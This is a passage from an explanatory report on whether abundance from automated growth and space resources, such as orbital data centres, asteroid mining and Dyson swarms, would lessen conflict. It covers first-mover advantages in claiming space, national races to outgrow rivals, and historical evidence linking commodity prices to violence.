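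Drexler's thousandfold expansion is therefore not possible on Earth unless most of the growth is in things like computing that can use energy far more efficiently. His argument about risk still largely holds. If utility is logarithmic and total resources grow sixtyfold, a party would need an 87 per cent chance of success to make trying to seize most of them worthwhile, compared with 92 per cent if they grow a thousandfold.

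A limit on heat creates a new problem for his argument, though, because every country shares the same atmosphere. If the world could tolerate 1,200 terawatts of added heat and one country produced 600, all the others together could produce only 600. The first country would keep all the benefit of its energy but suffer only part of the warming. Near the limit, energy on Earth would be zero-sum again, and a government that expected this would have a reason to build early and claim a large share, unless industry could expand into space.

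## When would resources in space be worth using?

Space is worth using once building there costs less than working around the Earth's limits. Computing could reach that point in the 2030s, because it mainly needs sunlight and only has to send data back to Earth. Materials from the Moon and asteroids would mostly supply machines already in space. Collectors around the Sun could one day supply trillions of times as much energy as people use now, but very little of it could come to Earth without overheating the planet.

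### Data centres in orbit

An orbital data centre is a satellite, or group of satellites, that runs computer chips on solar power. Its main attraction is steady sunlight. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit follows the line between day and night, so it is in the sun at least 90 per cent of the time. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that sunlight there averages 1,220 to 1,290 watts per square metre, compared with 270 to 410 at a good site on Earth, where night, clouds and the atmosphere reduce it. The same panel yields three to five times as much energy in orbit.

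Getting the panel there is expensive. Forethought puts the present cost of launch at about $1,500 per kilogram and calculates that solar power in orbit would match off-grid power on Earth at about $250. To supply one kilowatt around the clock, panels like those on SpaceX's Starlink satellites would cost $1,198 and weigh 17.56 kilograms. A site on Earth with solar panels, batteries and a backup gas turbine would cost $5,590. The difference is what the orbital version can afford to spend on launch:

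(5,590 − 1,198) / 17.56 = $250 per kilogram.

This threshold is too favourable to space. It counts the full cost of the ground plant against its first five years, which is how long the orbital panels last, but panels on the ground can last 20 years or more. Spreading the ground plant's cost over 20 years at 8 per cent interest would lower the threshold to about $60. Forethought's second threshold is a better guide. At around $50 per kilogram, solar power in orbit would be cheaper than any source now available on Earth, based on standard estimates of cost over a plant's whole life.

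Forethought also compares the full cost of a gigawatt of computing over five years, this time spreading the ground equipment over 20.

| Data centre | Total ($ billion) | Total without computing hardware ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, grid power | 37.6 | 12.0 |
| Earth, solar with gas backup | 36.8 | 11.2 |
| Earth, solar and batteries only | 42.5 | 16.9 |
| Orbit, launch at $250/kg | 48.2 | 22.6 |
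| Orbit, launch at $100/kg | 35.0 | 9.4 |
| Orbit, launch at $50/kg | 30.3 | 4.7 |

The last two rows also assume lighter equipment. Even in the best case, computing in orbit would be only 18 per cent cheaper than the cheapest option on Earth, because the chips cost the same wherever they run. The stronger attraction is that operators could expand without waiting for a grid connection or facing objections from neighbours.

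Sceptics expect much higher costs. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, reviewed four independent models in which computing in orbit costs roughly one and a half to more than three times as much as on the ground. (Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed SpaceX's plans.) At today's launch price, Forethought's figures would also imply that computing in orbit costs more than two and a half times as much, so the disagreement is probably about how far launch prices will fall.

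### Heat and broken chips

Radiator panels could cool computers in space, although critics often say the computers would overheat without air to carry the heat away. A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it, but a warm panel radiates quite well. By Forethought's figures, each square metre of a panel at 40 °C sheds 866 watts from its two faces combined, after allowing for the sunlight it absorbs. A gigawatt of computing would need about 1.2 square kilometres of radiator, a seventh of the area of its solar panels.

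Weight is the harder problem. The International Space Station's radiators, designed in the 1990s, shed about 13 watts of heat per kilogram. At that rate, the radiators for one gigawatt would weigh 77,000 tonnes and fill more than 500 of SpaceX's Starship rockets. Forethought thinks thin carbon-fibre panels running at higher temperatures could shed about 360 watts per kilogram, which would cut the number of rockets to 19. NASA has tested similar materials on the ground, but nobody has flown radiators this light at anything close to this scale.

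In orbit, broken chips would cost more than cooling. A Meta cluster of 16,384 chips had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, and technicians replaced the faulty parts. Forethought derives a chip failure rate of about 9 per cent a year. Without repairs in orbit, 38 per cent of the chips would be dead after five years, and the panels and radiators that served them would be wasted. The cost model therefore adds 38 per cent to the cost of everything except the chips. Radiation could raise the failure rate, although a Google chip survived about 20 times the dose it would receive in five years in orbit.

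Links between satellites carry at most about 100 gigabits a second, far too little for training a large AI model across thousands of chips. Answering users' questions is easier because each satellite can work alone. Google's Project Suncatcher, announced in November 2025, would fly satellites within about a kilometre of each other, which might make the links 10 to 20 times faster.

### What Starship has to achieve

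Forethought knows of no rocket besides SpaceX's Starship that could bring launch costs low enough in the next few years. It assumes a Starship costs $90 million to build. If SpaceX threw each rocket away after one flight, launch would cost about $475 per kilogram. Flying each rocket ten times would bring that down to $93, and flying it 25 times would bring it down to $51. Fuel and ground operations would keep the cost from falling below about $13. These are SpaceX's own costs, and without a competitor it could charge other companies far more.

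Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026 and released satellites there, according to Wall's *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time* (2026). On the next flight, in November, the launch tower's mechanical arms caught the returning upper stage for the first time, but the lower stage had to come down in the sea after a low-fuel alarm. Wall's *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (2026) notes that SpaceX has still not shown it can refly either stage quickly, which the low prices depend on.

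According to a notice from the American communications regulator, the FCC (2026), SpaceX applied in January for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites and called them a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses its star's full power. If each satellite ran on 100 kilowatts, a million of them would use about one part in 4,000 trillion of the Sun's power.

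The FCC licensed SpaceX's constellation of a million satellites on 25 November. According to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*, SpaceX must launch the first satellite by November 2033, a tenth of them by 2035 and half by November 2038. Neenan (2026) reports in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* that the constellation must be complete by November 2040. Canales points out that the FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only below 600 kilometres, while SpaceX wants nearly all the satellites to orbit higher.

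SpaceX aims to add 100 gigawatts of computing a year, nearly twice what all the world's data centres drew on average in 2025. It says this will take thousands of launches a year, but regulators have cleared only about 145. It may need far more than a few thousand. In Forethought's slow scenario, 1,095 launches carry 4 gigawatts, and at that rate 100 gigawatts would take about 27,000 launches. Elon Musk's target for 2030 is 10,000. Lighter satellites would reduce the number needed.

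China is building its own version. Its Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 satellites in operation and has run an Alibaba model in orbit. The consultancy BCG reports that China also plans a "space cloud" by 2030. However, the Long March 9, the planned Chinese rocket closest to Starship in size, is due to first fly between 2030 and 2033.

Forethought concludes that orbital data centres probably won't matter much before 2030 but could account for much, or even most, of the new computing capacity built during the 2030s. The consultancy Bain & Company also thinks they could begin to scale up early in that decade. Recent rocket flights make this more plausible, but to reach a launch price of $100 per kilogram, SpaceX still needs a rocket it can fly ten times with little repair.

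The forecast excludes the effects of transformative AI, which could delay the move to space. A Starship burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift 150 tonnes of cargo. Starlink-type panels would take about 66 days to generate as much energy as their launch fuel contained. Damon Binder's ground-based system would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to build it. People trying to expand the economy quickly would therefore keep building on Earth as long as there was room. Forethought suggests they might even burn the remaining oil and gas before moving to space.

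### Mining the Moon and asteroids

Using material that is already in space avoids most of the cost of launching it from Earth. Escaping the Moon's gravity takes 2.8 megajoules per kilogram, about a twentieth of the energy needed to escape Earth's. Because the Moon has no air, an electromagnetic track like Gerard O'Neill's mass driver could throw cargo into space without a rocket. At 100 times the acceleration of Earth's gravity, which metal can survive but people cannot, the track would be about three kilometres long. If the track turned half its electricity into motion, launching each kilogram would take 1.6 kilowatt-hours, which costs less than a dollar at ordinary prices. A solar panel made on the Moon would generate the energy used to launch it in about a day.

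Building the mine, the factory and the track is the expensive part. Lunar soil contains plenty of oxygen, silicon, iron and aluminium, and in 2023 the American company Blue Origin said it had made solar cells from simulated lunar soil. Nobody has yet made anything useful from the real soil on the Moon.

Water would probably be the first product, because electricity can split it into rocket fuel. When NASA crashed a spent rocket stage into a dark crater near the Moon's south pole in 2009, water made up about 5 per cent of the material thrown up. Lunar fuel would have to compete for customers with fuel from Earth. Delivering a kilogram of fuel to the Moon requires launching several kilograms into Earth orbit, so a lunar miner would have a comfortable margin if launch costs $1,500 per kilogram. Cheaper launches would make a lunar mine easier to start, but at $50 per kilogram that margin would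 almost disappear.

Space mining companies have had little success so far. Planetary Resources and Deep Space Industries, the best-known asteroid miners of the 2010s, both sold themselves to other firms by 2019 without reaching an asteroid. AstroForge lost contact with its probe soon after launch in February 2025. The same rocket carried an Intuitive Machines lander that took a NASA drill to the Moon to look for ice, but the lander fell on its side and the drill never reached the soil. The largest asteroid sample so far is the 122 grams that a NASA science mission brought back in 2023, at a cost of more than $1 billion. A commercial mission would be cheaper, but the cost has to fall from almost $10 million per gram to around a cent before copper is worth bringing back.

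Precious metals look more promising, but bringing back a lot of them would lower their price. Newspapers have valued the metal-rich asteroid Psyche at $10 quintillion, more than 80,000 times the world's yearly economic output. That figure multiplies an enormous tonnage by prices that are high only because the metals are scarce. Mines produce around 170 tonnes of platinum a year. Suppose an asteroid miner brought back another 170, and the price had to fall by three-quarters to sell the extra metal. The miner would earn a quarter of what it had expected, and total platinum sales that year would bring in half as much money as before.

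This fall in price supports the argument about abundance. Aluminium was a luxury until electrolysis made it cheap after 1886, and everyone who has since flown in an aircraft has benefited. But it would also make the first mission harder to fund, because investors would expect the same collapse in price.

Helium-3, a rare form of helium that the Sun has deposited in lunar soil, is often proposed as a fuel for fusion power. A tonne of soil contains about 10 milligrams. Fusing that amount with deuterium, a form of hydrogen, would release about 6 billion joules, as much as burning a quarter of a tonne of coal. Meeting today's energy demand this way would mean processing over 100 billion tonnes of lunar soil a year, about as much as all the material people now extract from the Earth annually. Engineers have yet to build a power station that uses even an easier kind of fusion. Today's buyers use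 helium-3 to cool quantum computers and detect radiation. The American company Interlune has agreed to sell up to 10,000 litres a year to Bluefors, a Finnish maker of refrigeration equipment. That amount would weigh only 1.3 kilograms, but producing it would mean processing at least 130,000 tonnes of soil.

### What could reach people on Earth?

Data is the easiest thing to send home. A satellite can collect a gigawatt of sunlight, use it to design a drug or answer questions, and transmit the results while its radiators send the heat into space. People on Earth would benefit from the energy without the warming. Small amounts of very valuable metal could also be worth the cost of shipping to Earth. Iron, water and ordinary building materials would be worth far more in orbit than on the ground.

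Power is harder to send to Earth. A solar power satellite would turn its electricity into microwaves, and an antenna on the ground would turn them back. The best laboratory test, in 1975, delivered 54 per cent of the original electricity. At that efficiency, the orbital panel's three- to fivefold advantage would shrink to between 1.6 and 2.7 times. A satellite orbiting 36,000 kilometres up, to stay above one place, would also need a transmitter about a kilometre wide and a receiving station several kilometres wide. Forethought notes that solar power in space would lose its cost advantage if the energy had to be beamed back to Earth.

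Even if power from space were free, the limit on waste heat would still restrict how much of it Earth could use. About 1,200 terawatts of beamed power would reach that limit on its own. Resources in space can support growth far beyond that point only if the factories and computers that use them are in space too. The owners of those factories and computers would become richer, but someone on Earth who wanted more land would gain nothing unless they were willing to move there.

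### Taking Mercury apart

The most ambitious plan is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun that would capture nearly all its light. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how to build one out of Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg were studying whether a civilisation could spread between galaxies, and the swarm would supply the energy to launch the probes.

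The plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Their electricity would run mining machines and launch rock into space, where factories would turn it into solar collectors that beam power back to the mines. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power, a tenth of that power goes into lifting rock, half the rock is suitable, and each collector takes five years to make and move into place.

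Mercury gets about seven times as much sunlight per square metre as the Earth does. On these assumptions, one square kilometre of collectors would lift about a million tonnes of rock a year, enough to make 136 square kilometres of new collectors, or 680 over five years. The new collectors would then start lifting rock too, so the swarm would grow several hundredfold every five years. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the whole planet would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years. This schedule depends mostly on the five years it takes to make a collector. If that took one year, the planet would be gone in about a decade by the same arithmetic.

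The plan accounts for the energy for processing the rock, but not the time and materials needed to build the mines, launchers and factories, which would have to multiply as quickly as the collectors. It assumes complete automation and a five-year wait that stays the same however many collectors are under construction. It also does not establish whether Mercury has enough of the scarcer elements used in electronics.

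Heat is a more serious omission. The essay *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that if the Sun's entire output reached the planet and turned into heat, the surface would have to be about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. Rock melts at around 2,000 kelvin. If half the power lifted rock and the other half became heat, the work would take about 850 years with the surface kept at 2,000 kelvin, and more than 13,000 years at 1,000 kelvin. The essay estimates that the planet would reach its maximum temperature about two decades into the plan.

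This objection rules out the proposed timetable but hardly weakens the case for abundance. Even if Mercury were kept at 1,000 kelvin, the rock lifted in one year would make enough collectors to supply nearly 300 million times the energy humanity uses today. A complete swarm might not need the whole planet either. Half of Mercury, spread around the Sun, would make collectors as heavy as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick, but Armstrong and Sandberg expect most of the surface to be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, stretched over stiffer struts. If the average thickness were under four thousandths of a millimetre, half the asteroid belt would be enough. Asteroids are also easier to keep cool, because they are small and far apart.

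No government could start on this today, and the 31-year figure is not a forecast. But the calculation shows that the size of the first investment hardly matters once machines can copy themselves, so a lot may depend on who starts first.

### Forty-four doublings

The Sun's output is about 19 trillion times present human energy use, or about 44 doublings away (2^44 is 17.6 trillion). If energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, it would reach that level in about 1,300 years. If it doubled every one to two years, as Binder expects an automated economy to do, it would get there in 44 to 88 years. The first six doublings would reach the Earth's heat limit, and the other 38 would rely on energy used in space.

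Eric Drexler's thousandfold expansion requires only ten doublings. It would use one part in 19 billion of the Sun's output, so the physical objection to his argument no longer holds if the parties can use what they own in space. If they wanted to keep doubling after that, they would eventually face a physical limit again.

Expanding to other stars could let an economy keep growing for a very long time, but not exponentially. An economy that doubled every year and already used all of the Sun's output would need a second sun a year later, and the nearest other star is more than four light years away. Ships cannot travel faster than light, so a civilisation spreading in all directions can at most fill a sphere whose radius grows at that speed and whose volume grows with the cube of time. After 1,000 years of expansion, doubling that volume would take at least another 260 years, and after 10,000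 years it would take at least another 2,600.

The expansion of the universe ultimately limits the resources we could use, because it carries distant galaxies out of reach. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light could eventually reach about 4 billion galaxies. If each had as many stars as the Milky Way, and every star were as bright as the Sun, energy use would reach their total output after only 70 more doublings.

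Steady doubling can also reach a limit with little warning. If an economy's energy use doubled every year, it would be using less than a thousandth of the Sun's output ten years before it needed all of it. In the final year, its use would rise from half the Sun's output to all of it. After that, its members could keep growing at the same pace only by taking energy from one another.

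## Could whoever moves first take most of the new resources?

A bloc that started first could end up with nearly everything if its economy doubled every year or two and its rivals could not copy its technology in time. In space, where nobody yet owns the new resources, a temporary lead could become permanent. Eric Drexler's case for sharing works best if each side can count on about half of the total. A large advantage from starting first would undermine that expectation, and the prospect of abundance would then give each side a reason to race.

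### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The obvious way to get one is through military power. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could get one through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

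National economies have recently doubled about every 30 years, and when two countries grow at the same percentage rate, the gap between them stays in proportion. Automation could change this. Once a country can turn output into robots and AI, more output brings more labour, which brings still more output, so growth itself speeds up. Davidson models the process with a hyperbolic equation,

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

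where Y₀ is starting output, t is time in years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose A starts with 60 per cent of world output and B with 40 per cent, the two neither trade nor copy each other, and k is 0.001. A initially grows at 6 per cent a year and B at 4 per cent.

| Years | A's output | B's output | A's share |
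|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Two months later the equation gives A infinite output, so the equation must fail at some point. But A could still produce most of the total without infinite growth. Suppose each economy accelerates only until it doubles every two years, the slower end of Damon Binder's range, and then keeps growing at that rate. A reaches that rate more than eight years before B and completes about four doublings in the meantime, which leaves it with 18 times B's output, or 95 per cent of the total. If the limit were one doubling a year, A would have over 99 per cent.

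### Four objections

Because countries can trade, having the largest economy isn't enough to pull ahead. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it tried to grow alone, the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to leave the rest behind. He thinks a country that leads in AI could reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A similar rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, would give the United States about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

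No country is self-sufficient, however. Making advanced chips takes many steps in different countries, and an isolated United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson doesn't think this would stop a determined leader. If a sudden break cut everyone's output to a third, a country with over half of the total would still have over half. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms. He suggests the loss might last only weeks if output were doubling weekly. At Binder's pace, recovery would take one and a half to three years. The losses would also be unequal, since the bloc that kept the chipmaking machines or the rare earths would suffer less.

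The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that technology spreads. Followers can copy what a leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. He expects American AI companies to compete to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. A German factory might use an American system to learn to build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power might do so. An American-led alliance that wanted to outgrow authoritarian states might also do so, by extending today's chip controls. Otherwise he expects a good deal of technology to spread, though he says he is least certain about this.

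Rivals would have to copy faster too, however, to keep up. If AI made the leader's engineers a hundred times faster, rivals without AI who still took a year to dismantle and imitate a product would end up a century behind at today's pace of progress. Rivals with AI almost as good as the leader's could stay much closer. Keeping its best AI to itself may therefore matter more to the leader than hiding the design of its robots.

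Finally, the members of a winning bloc might fear one another. If 100 people each own an equal part of the economy, 51 of them can leave the other 49 behind, and then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson doubts that this fear would stop them. A shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and if the leader were a single country, its government could stop a faction from breaking away.

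Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the world, which he thinks is plausible but unlikely. The company would have to overtake a global stock of productive capital worth about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and its capital doubled every month, it could get there in nine months. With a doubling time of one year, it would have only $1.7 trillion by then.

A country can outgrow a rival without being able to dominate it. The American economy is roughly 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot dictate to Russia because Russia could respond with nuclear weapons. In Forethought's conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill suggest that having twice a rival's output could amount to a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. That would follow if growth came from better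 technology. Binder's automated economy instead doubles by building more of today's machines, which would give a country more missiles but no new way to stop its rival's missiles.

### Telling a lasting lead from a passing one

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma of the research organisation RAND distinguishes a temporary head start from what he calls a decisive economic advantage, in which the lead reinforces itself faster than rivals can catch up. He tracks two main gaps between a leader and a follower, one in the quality of their AI and the other in how widely their economies use it. Copying shrinks both gaps, but wider use also produces data and experience that improve the AI, and better AI encourages wider use.

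If the quality gap would shrink by itself at a rate a, and the usage gap at a rate b, the lead grows when

β × ρ > a × b,

where β measures how much wider use improves the AI and ρ how much better AI widens its use. In one of Sytsma's examples, both gaps shrink at 0.25 a year, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The left side is 0.005 and the right side 0.0625, so the lead fades. In another, the gaps shrink at 0.2 a year but β and ρ are both 0.9, so the left side is 0.81 against 0.04 and the lead grows. A shortage of chips or power can interrupt this loop, but it may also protect the leader, if the leader spends its extra income on hardware that the follower cannot afford. And if better AI speeds up AI research by more than copying helps the follower, the quality gap widens by itself.

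Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different parameter values. The leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years in 39 to 62 per cent of them, depending on how long the initial head start lasted and how quickly investment responded. The lead faded in about a fifth of the simulations. In the rest it was still growing, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer than the follower.

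These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the range of values Sytsma chose. He drew the rate of change in the quality gap uniformly at random from between −0.3 and 0.5, so by assumption AI improved itself fast enough to widen the gap in over 60 per cent of the runs. That happened in 96 per cent of the runs that ended with a hundredfold gap. The model is more useful for showing what to measure. The size of a lead matters less than signs that the lead is reinforcing itself, such as rapid adoption, heavy reinvestment in hardware and AI that learns a lot from being used.

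The timing of a response matters too. In Sytsma's simulations, the follower could restrict the leader's chips, supplies and infrastructure once the leader was five times richer. Medium-strength restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in two-thirds of the runs without self-improving AI, but in only 6 per cent of the runs with it. A government that believed these results would want to act early, before it could know whether its rival's lead would last, and might sabotage or attack a rival whose lead would have faded anyway.

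### Turning a lead into ownership of space

Davidson's second argument is that a leading country could make its lead permanent by taking resources that nobody owns. A technological lead normally ends when the leader reaches the limits of what is physically possible and the others catch up. But suppose the leader had 90 per cent of world output when industry became able to expand into space, and took 90 per cent of the solar system. Its rivals could later match all its technology and still have only a tenth of the solar system's energy. For the lead to grow, Davidson says, the race for space would have to favour the leader disproportionately, so that a country with 60 per cent of output could take more than 90 per cent of the resources. He calls this plausible but does not try to settle whether it would happen.

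A head start could let the first mover take most of the new resources. By one estimate, a Dyson swarm that powered its own construction would multiply its solar collectors about 80-fold in four years, doubling every seven or eight months. If the first builder began with $500 million, a rival that started four years later would have to invest $40 billion to catch up. Even a swarm that captured a thousandth of the Sun's output would supply about 19 billion times the energy people use now.

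The first builder's advantage depends heavily on the doubling time. The table shows the first builder's final share if both builders invest the same amount and grow at the same rate until they have used all the resources.

| Doubling time | One year ahead | Four years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6 months | 75% | 99% |
| One year | 67% | 94% |
| Two years | 59% | 80% |

In the top row, the builder that is four years late gets a little over 1 per cent of the total. If the total grew a thousandfold, that share would still make it about 25 times richer than when it started with half of today's resources, but its rival would have 80 times as much industry. In Drexler's model with logarithmic utility, a party that expects such a small share gains from trying to seize most of the total once its chance of success passes about 43 per cent, compared with 92 per cent if it expects half.

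The position of solar collectors could add to the first mover's advantage. Collectors close to the Sun shade any further out, so rivals might race inwards until their equipment could no longer get rid of its heat.

Critics doubt that anyone would get a four-year start. Machines that could copy themselves in space could probably do so on Earth as well, so every country that had them would already be expanding as fast as it could. Waiting even a year would be like the United States choosing not to grow for a century. A secret start also looks unlikely, because most of the technology does not exist yet and developing it would take a programme larger than Apollo, though a builder might disguise the first collectors as part of an asteroid mine. These arguments are persuasive if countries have equal technology, but less so if one is several years behind in robotics.

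### Could one country shut others out?

The United States is far ahead in rockets. According to CSET's *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market*, it leads the world on nearly every measure, including the number of launches and the mass carried to orbit, and SpaceX carries out more than five of every six American launches. China's closest equivalent to Starship is still years from its first flight.

Some strategists ask whether such a lead could become control of space. *Global Space Futures 2050* (2023) describes "a unique type of security dilemma" for the United States, which regards freedom of action in space as a vital interest but does not control space in law or in practice. It suggests America might look for technical ways to dominate space. Armed satellites, for instance, could in principle attack a rival's rockets as they climb, when they are easy to see.

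Such a blockade would be hard to sustain. China, India, Russia and the United States have all destroyed their own satellites with missiles, so an excluded country could threaten the blockading fleet from the ground. Debris from the fighting would endanger everyone's satellites, including the leader's. Shooting down a nuclear power's rockets could also start a war on Earth. A country would have to be far ahead in both launch and defence before a blockade looked safe.

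A company might end up in control. The researchers Terzi and Marcuzzi warn that dependence on a single launch provider could become irreversible, according to the University of Cambridge's Bennett School (2026). They add that a company's decisions about safety zones on the Moon or claims to resources could come to look like acts of government. The US government could tell an American company not to launch for a rival, but it might also be unable to do without that company.

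For now, a lead in launch is worth much less than a lead in building factories in space that can make more factories. If a company launches the same number of satellites every year for five years, a later entrant can match its stock by spending a similar amount. The lead starts to compound only when the factories can copy themselves. Governments are racing anyway. According to the Belfer Center's *New Space Race*, in March 2026 NASA announced a $20 billion plan for a permanent lunar outpost, aiming to beat China back to the Moon.

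### Why restraint is unstable

Even countries that start out equal have reason to race. Suppose two economies of the same size can each grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, which is roughly Binder's figure for automated factories running day and night, before he subtracts delays and consumption. If A reinvests everything it makes, while B reinvests half and spends the rest on its people, B grows at only 0.4. After two years, A is 4.95 times its original size (e^1.6) and B is 2.23 times its original size (e^0.8), so A is about twice as large as B. After five years, A is more than seven times as large.

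B can avoid falling behind by reinvesting everything too. The two then stay equal, as they would if both reinvested half, but neither population enjoys any of the growth. Both would prefer mutual restraint, but each ends up relatively larger by reinvesting more, whatever the other does. A government that could hold down consumption without losing an election would have an advantage. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state might lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance.

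B could consume more if it felt safe with a smaller economy, so the strong defences that Drexler hopes for matter a great deal. Without them, a party that wanted only a comfortable life might have to postpone it until no resources were left to claim.

### Burning the cosmic commons

Racing could also consume what the racers are competing for. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, models an extreme case in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), in which colonists spread from star to star. He assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed stars, so each star goes to whoever arrives first. A colony uses its star's resources to grow and then launches ships, many of which fail on the way. Colonies differ in their aims and cannot control one another, so after enough generations the frontier belongs to the descendants of whoever moved fastest, whatever the first colonists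 wanted.

If each frontier colony regularly founded ten more, some could launch sooner, with fewer resources, or fly further between stops, and still leave at least one successor. Those colonies would pull ahead and claim the next stars. Colonies could trade any surplus of successors for speed in this way, so at the very front, all the ships a colony launches would together found just one new colony on average.

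The waste could be enormous. If only one ship in a trillion survives the journey, only one in a million survives each half of it. Making the ships twice as tough has the same effect as halving the distance, so a million tough ships would leave as many survivors as a trillion ordinary ones. Colonists would therefore be willing to spend up to a million times as much on each tough ship. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks, because colonists would use up the resources that support quick growth and leave those that take longer to exploit. *The Great Filter*, another of his essays, applies the same logic to growth in general. Colonists who travel too slowly or stay too long "become outnumbered by others".

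The result depends on a lack of property rights and on many generations of colonists. Sandberg (2018) points out in *Space races* that a civilisation could launch probes directly at distant galaxies, which would leave few generations for selection to act on. Within the solar system, messages take hours instead of years, so owners could defend their claims much more easily. Hanson (2008) himself says in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

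Sandberg describes another way for one group to take everything, without generations of selection. If two groups start from the same place at the same time, the richer one can send equally heavy probes to every target its rival has chosen and spend its extra energy making them faster. The poorer group could concentrate on a few targets, but a richer group that saw the plan could do the same. A group with slightly more resources could therefore win every contested galaxy. This advantage disappears once both sides' probes travel as fast as dust and engineering allow, and secrecy would help the weaker side.

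Launching early matters little over intergalactic distances. On a journey of a billion light years at close to the speed of light, travelling one part in a billion faster makes up for a year's delay. Sandberg concludes that rational competitors might wait until their technology stopped improving. That would reduce the pressure to launch early, but the richer group would still win.

### When would shares match starting strength?

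A and B would keep their original 60 and 40 per cent shares only if they began expanding at almost the same time. With output doubling every year, a three-month head start would raise A's share to 64 per cent. They would also need to have equally good technology and reinvest the same fraction of their output. A's larger size would have to give it no advantage in growth rate, which is more likely if the two trade freely or copy each other quickly. Neither could block the other's launches, shade its collectors or seize what it had built, and treaties against seizure would help only if both sides kept them.

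Davidson thinks a country with 60 per cent of output might well get no more than 60 per cent of the new resources, especially if others foresaw that letting it take everything would leave them at its mercy. But dividing space in proportion to strength would make any inequality at the time of the division permanent. Countries that expected to fall behind would want to settle the shares early, while those that expected to pull ahead would want to wait.

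## Does the historical record show that abundance reduces conflict?

The historical record only partly supports the idea that abundance reduces conflict. Violence tends to fall when ordinary people can earn more and to rise when there is more wealth to seize, and a new source of wealth often increases both earnings and the amount there is to seize. When new territory opened, rivals mostly stayed at peace where there was little profit to be made or where they were already on good terms. All of this evidence comes from economies that ran on human labour and changes far smaller than a thousandfold.

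### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Someone with a good wage gives up more by joining an armed group, so higher incomes should reduce fighting. Economists call this the opportunity cost effect. But a richer target is more tempting to attack, which they call the rapacity effect. Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, looked for both effects in Colombia, where guerrillas, paramilitaries and the army were at war. They compared the country's two main exports, coffee and oil, because growing coffee takes many workers and pumping oil takes few.

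They counted attacks, clashes and deaths in more than 950 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. As world prices changed, they compared violence in places that produced a lot of each commodity with violence in places that produced little. Fighting in one Colombian town hardly affects the world price of coffee, so when differences in violence follow the price, the price is probably the cause.

The price of coffee fell by 68 per cent between 1997 and 2003. As a result, coffee-growing municipalities had 18 per cent more guerrilla attacks, 31 per cent more paramilitary attacks and 14 per cent more deaths than other areas. Wages and working hours also fell there. A rise in the price of oil, by contrast, increased violence. The price rose by 137 per cent between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks rose by an extra 14 per cent in oil-producing areas. Local governments there were collecting more oil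 revenue, and armed groups wanted it. In a 2008 draft, Dube and Vargas mention six oil towns whose mayors had given one paramilitary group control of over half their budgets.

### Evidence from other countries

In *This mine is mine!*, Berman, Couttenier and colleagues (2017) divided the whole of Africa into squares about 55 kilometres wide and tracked violence in each from 1997 to 2010, along with the world price of the main mineral mined there. A large price rise (one standard deviation) increased the chance of violence in a mining area in a given year from 16.9 to 22.5 per cent. They estimate that the long boom in mineral prices accounted for 14 to 24 per cent of the average violence in African countries over the period. Some of that violence happened far from any mine, because rebels spent mining proceeds on fighting elsewhere. After a group captured a mining area, its fighting roughly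 tripled.

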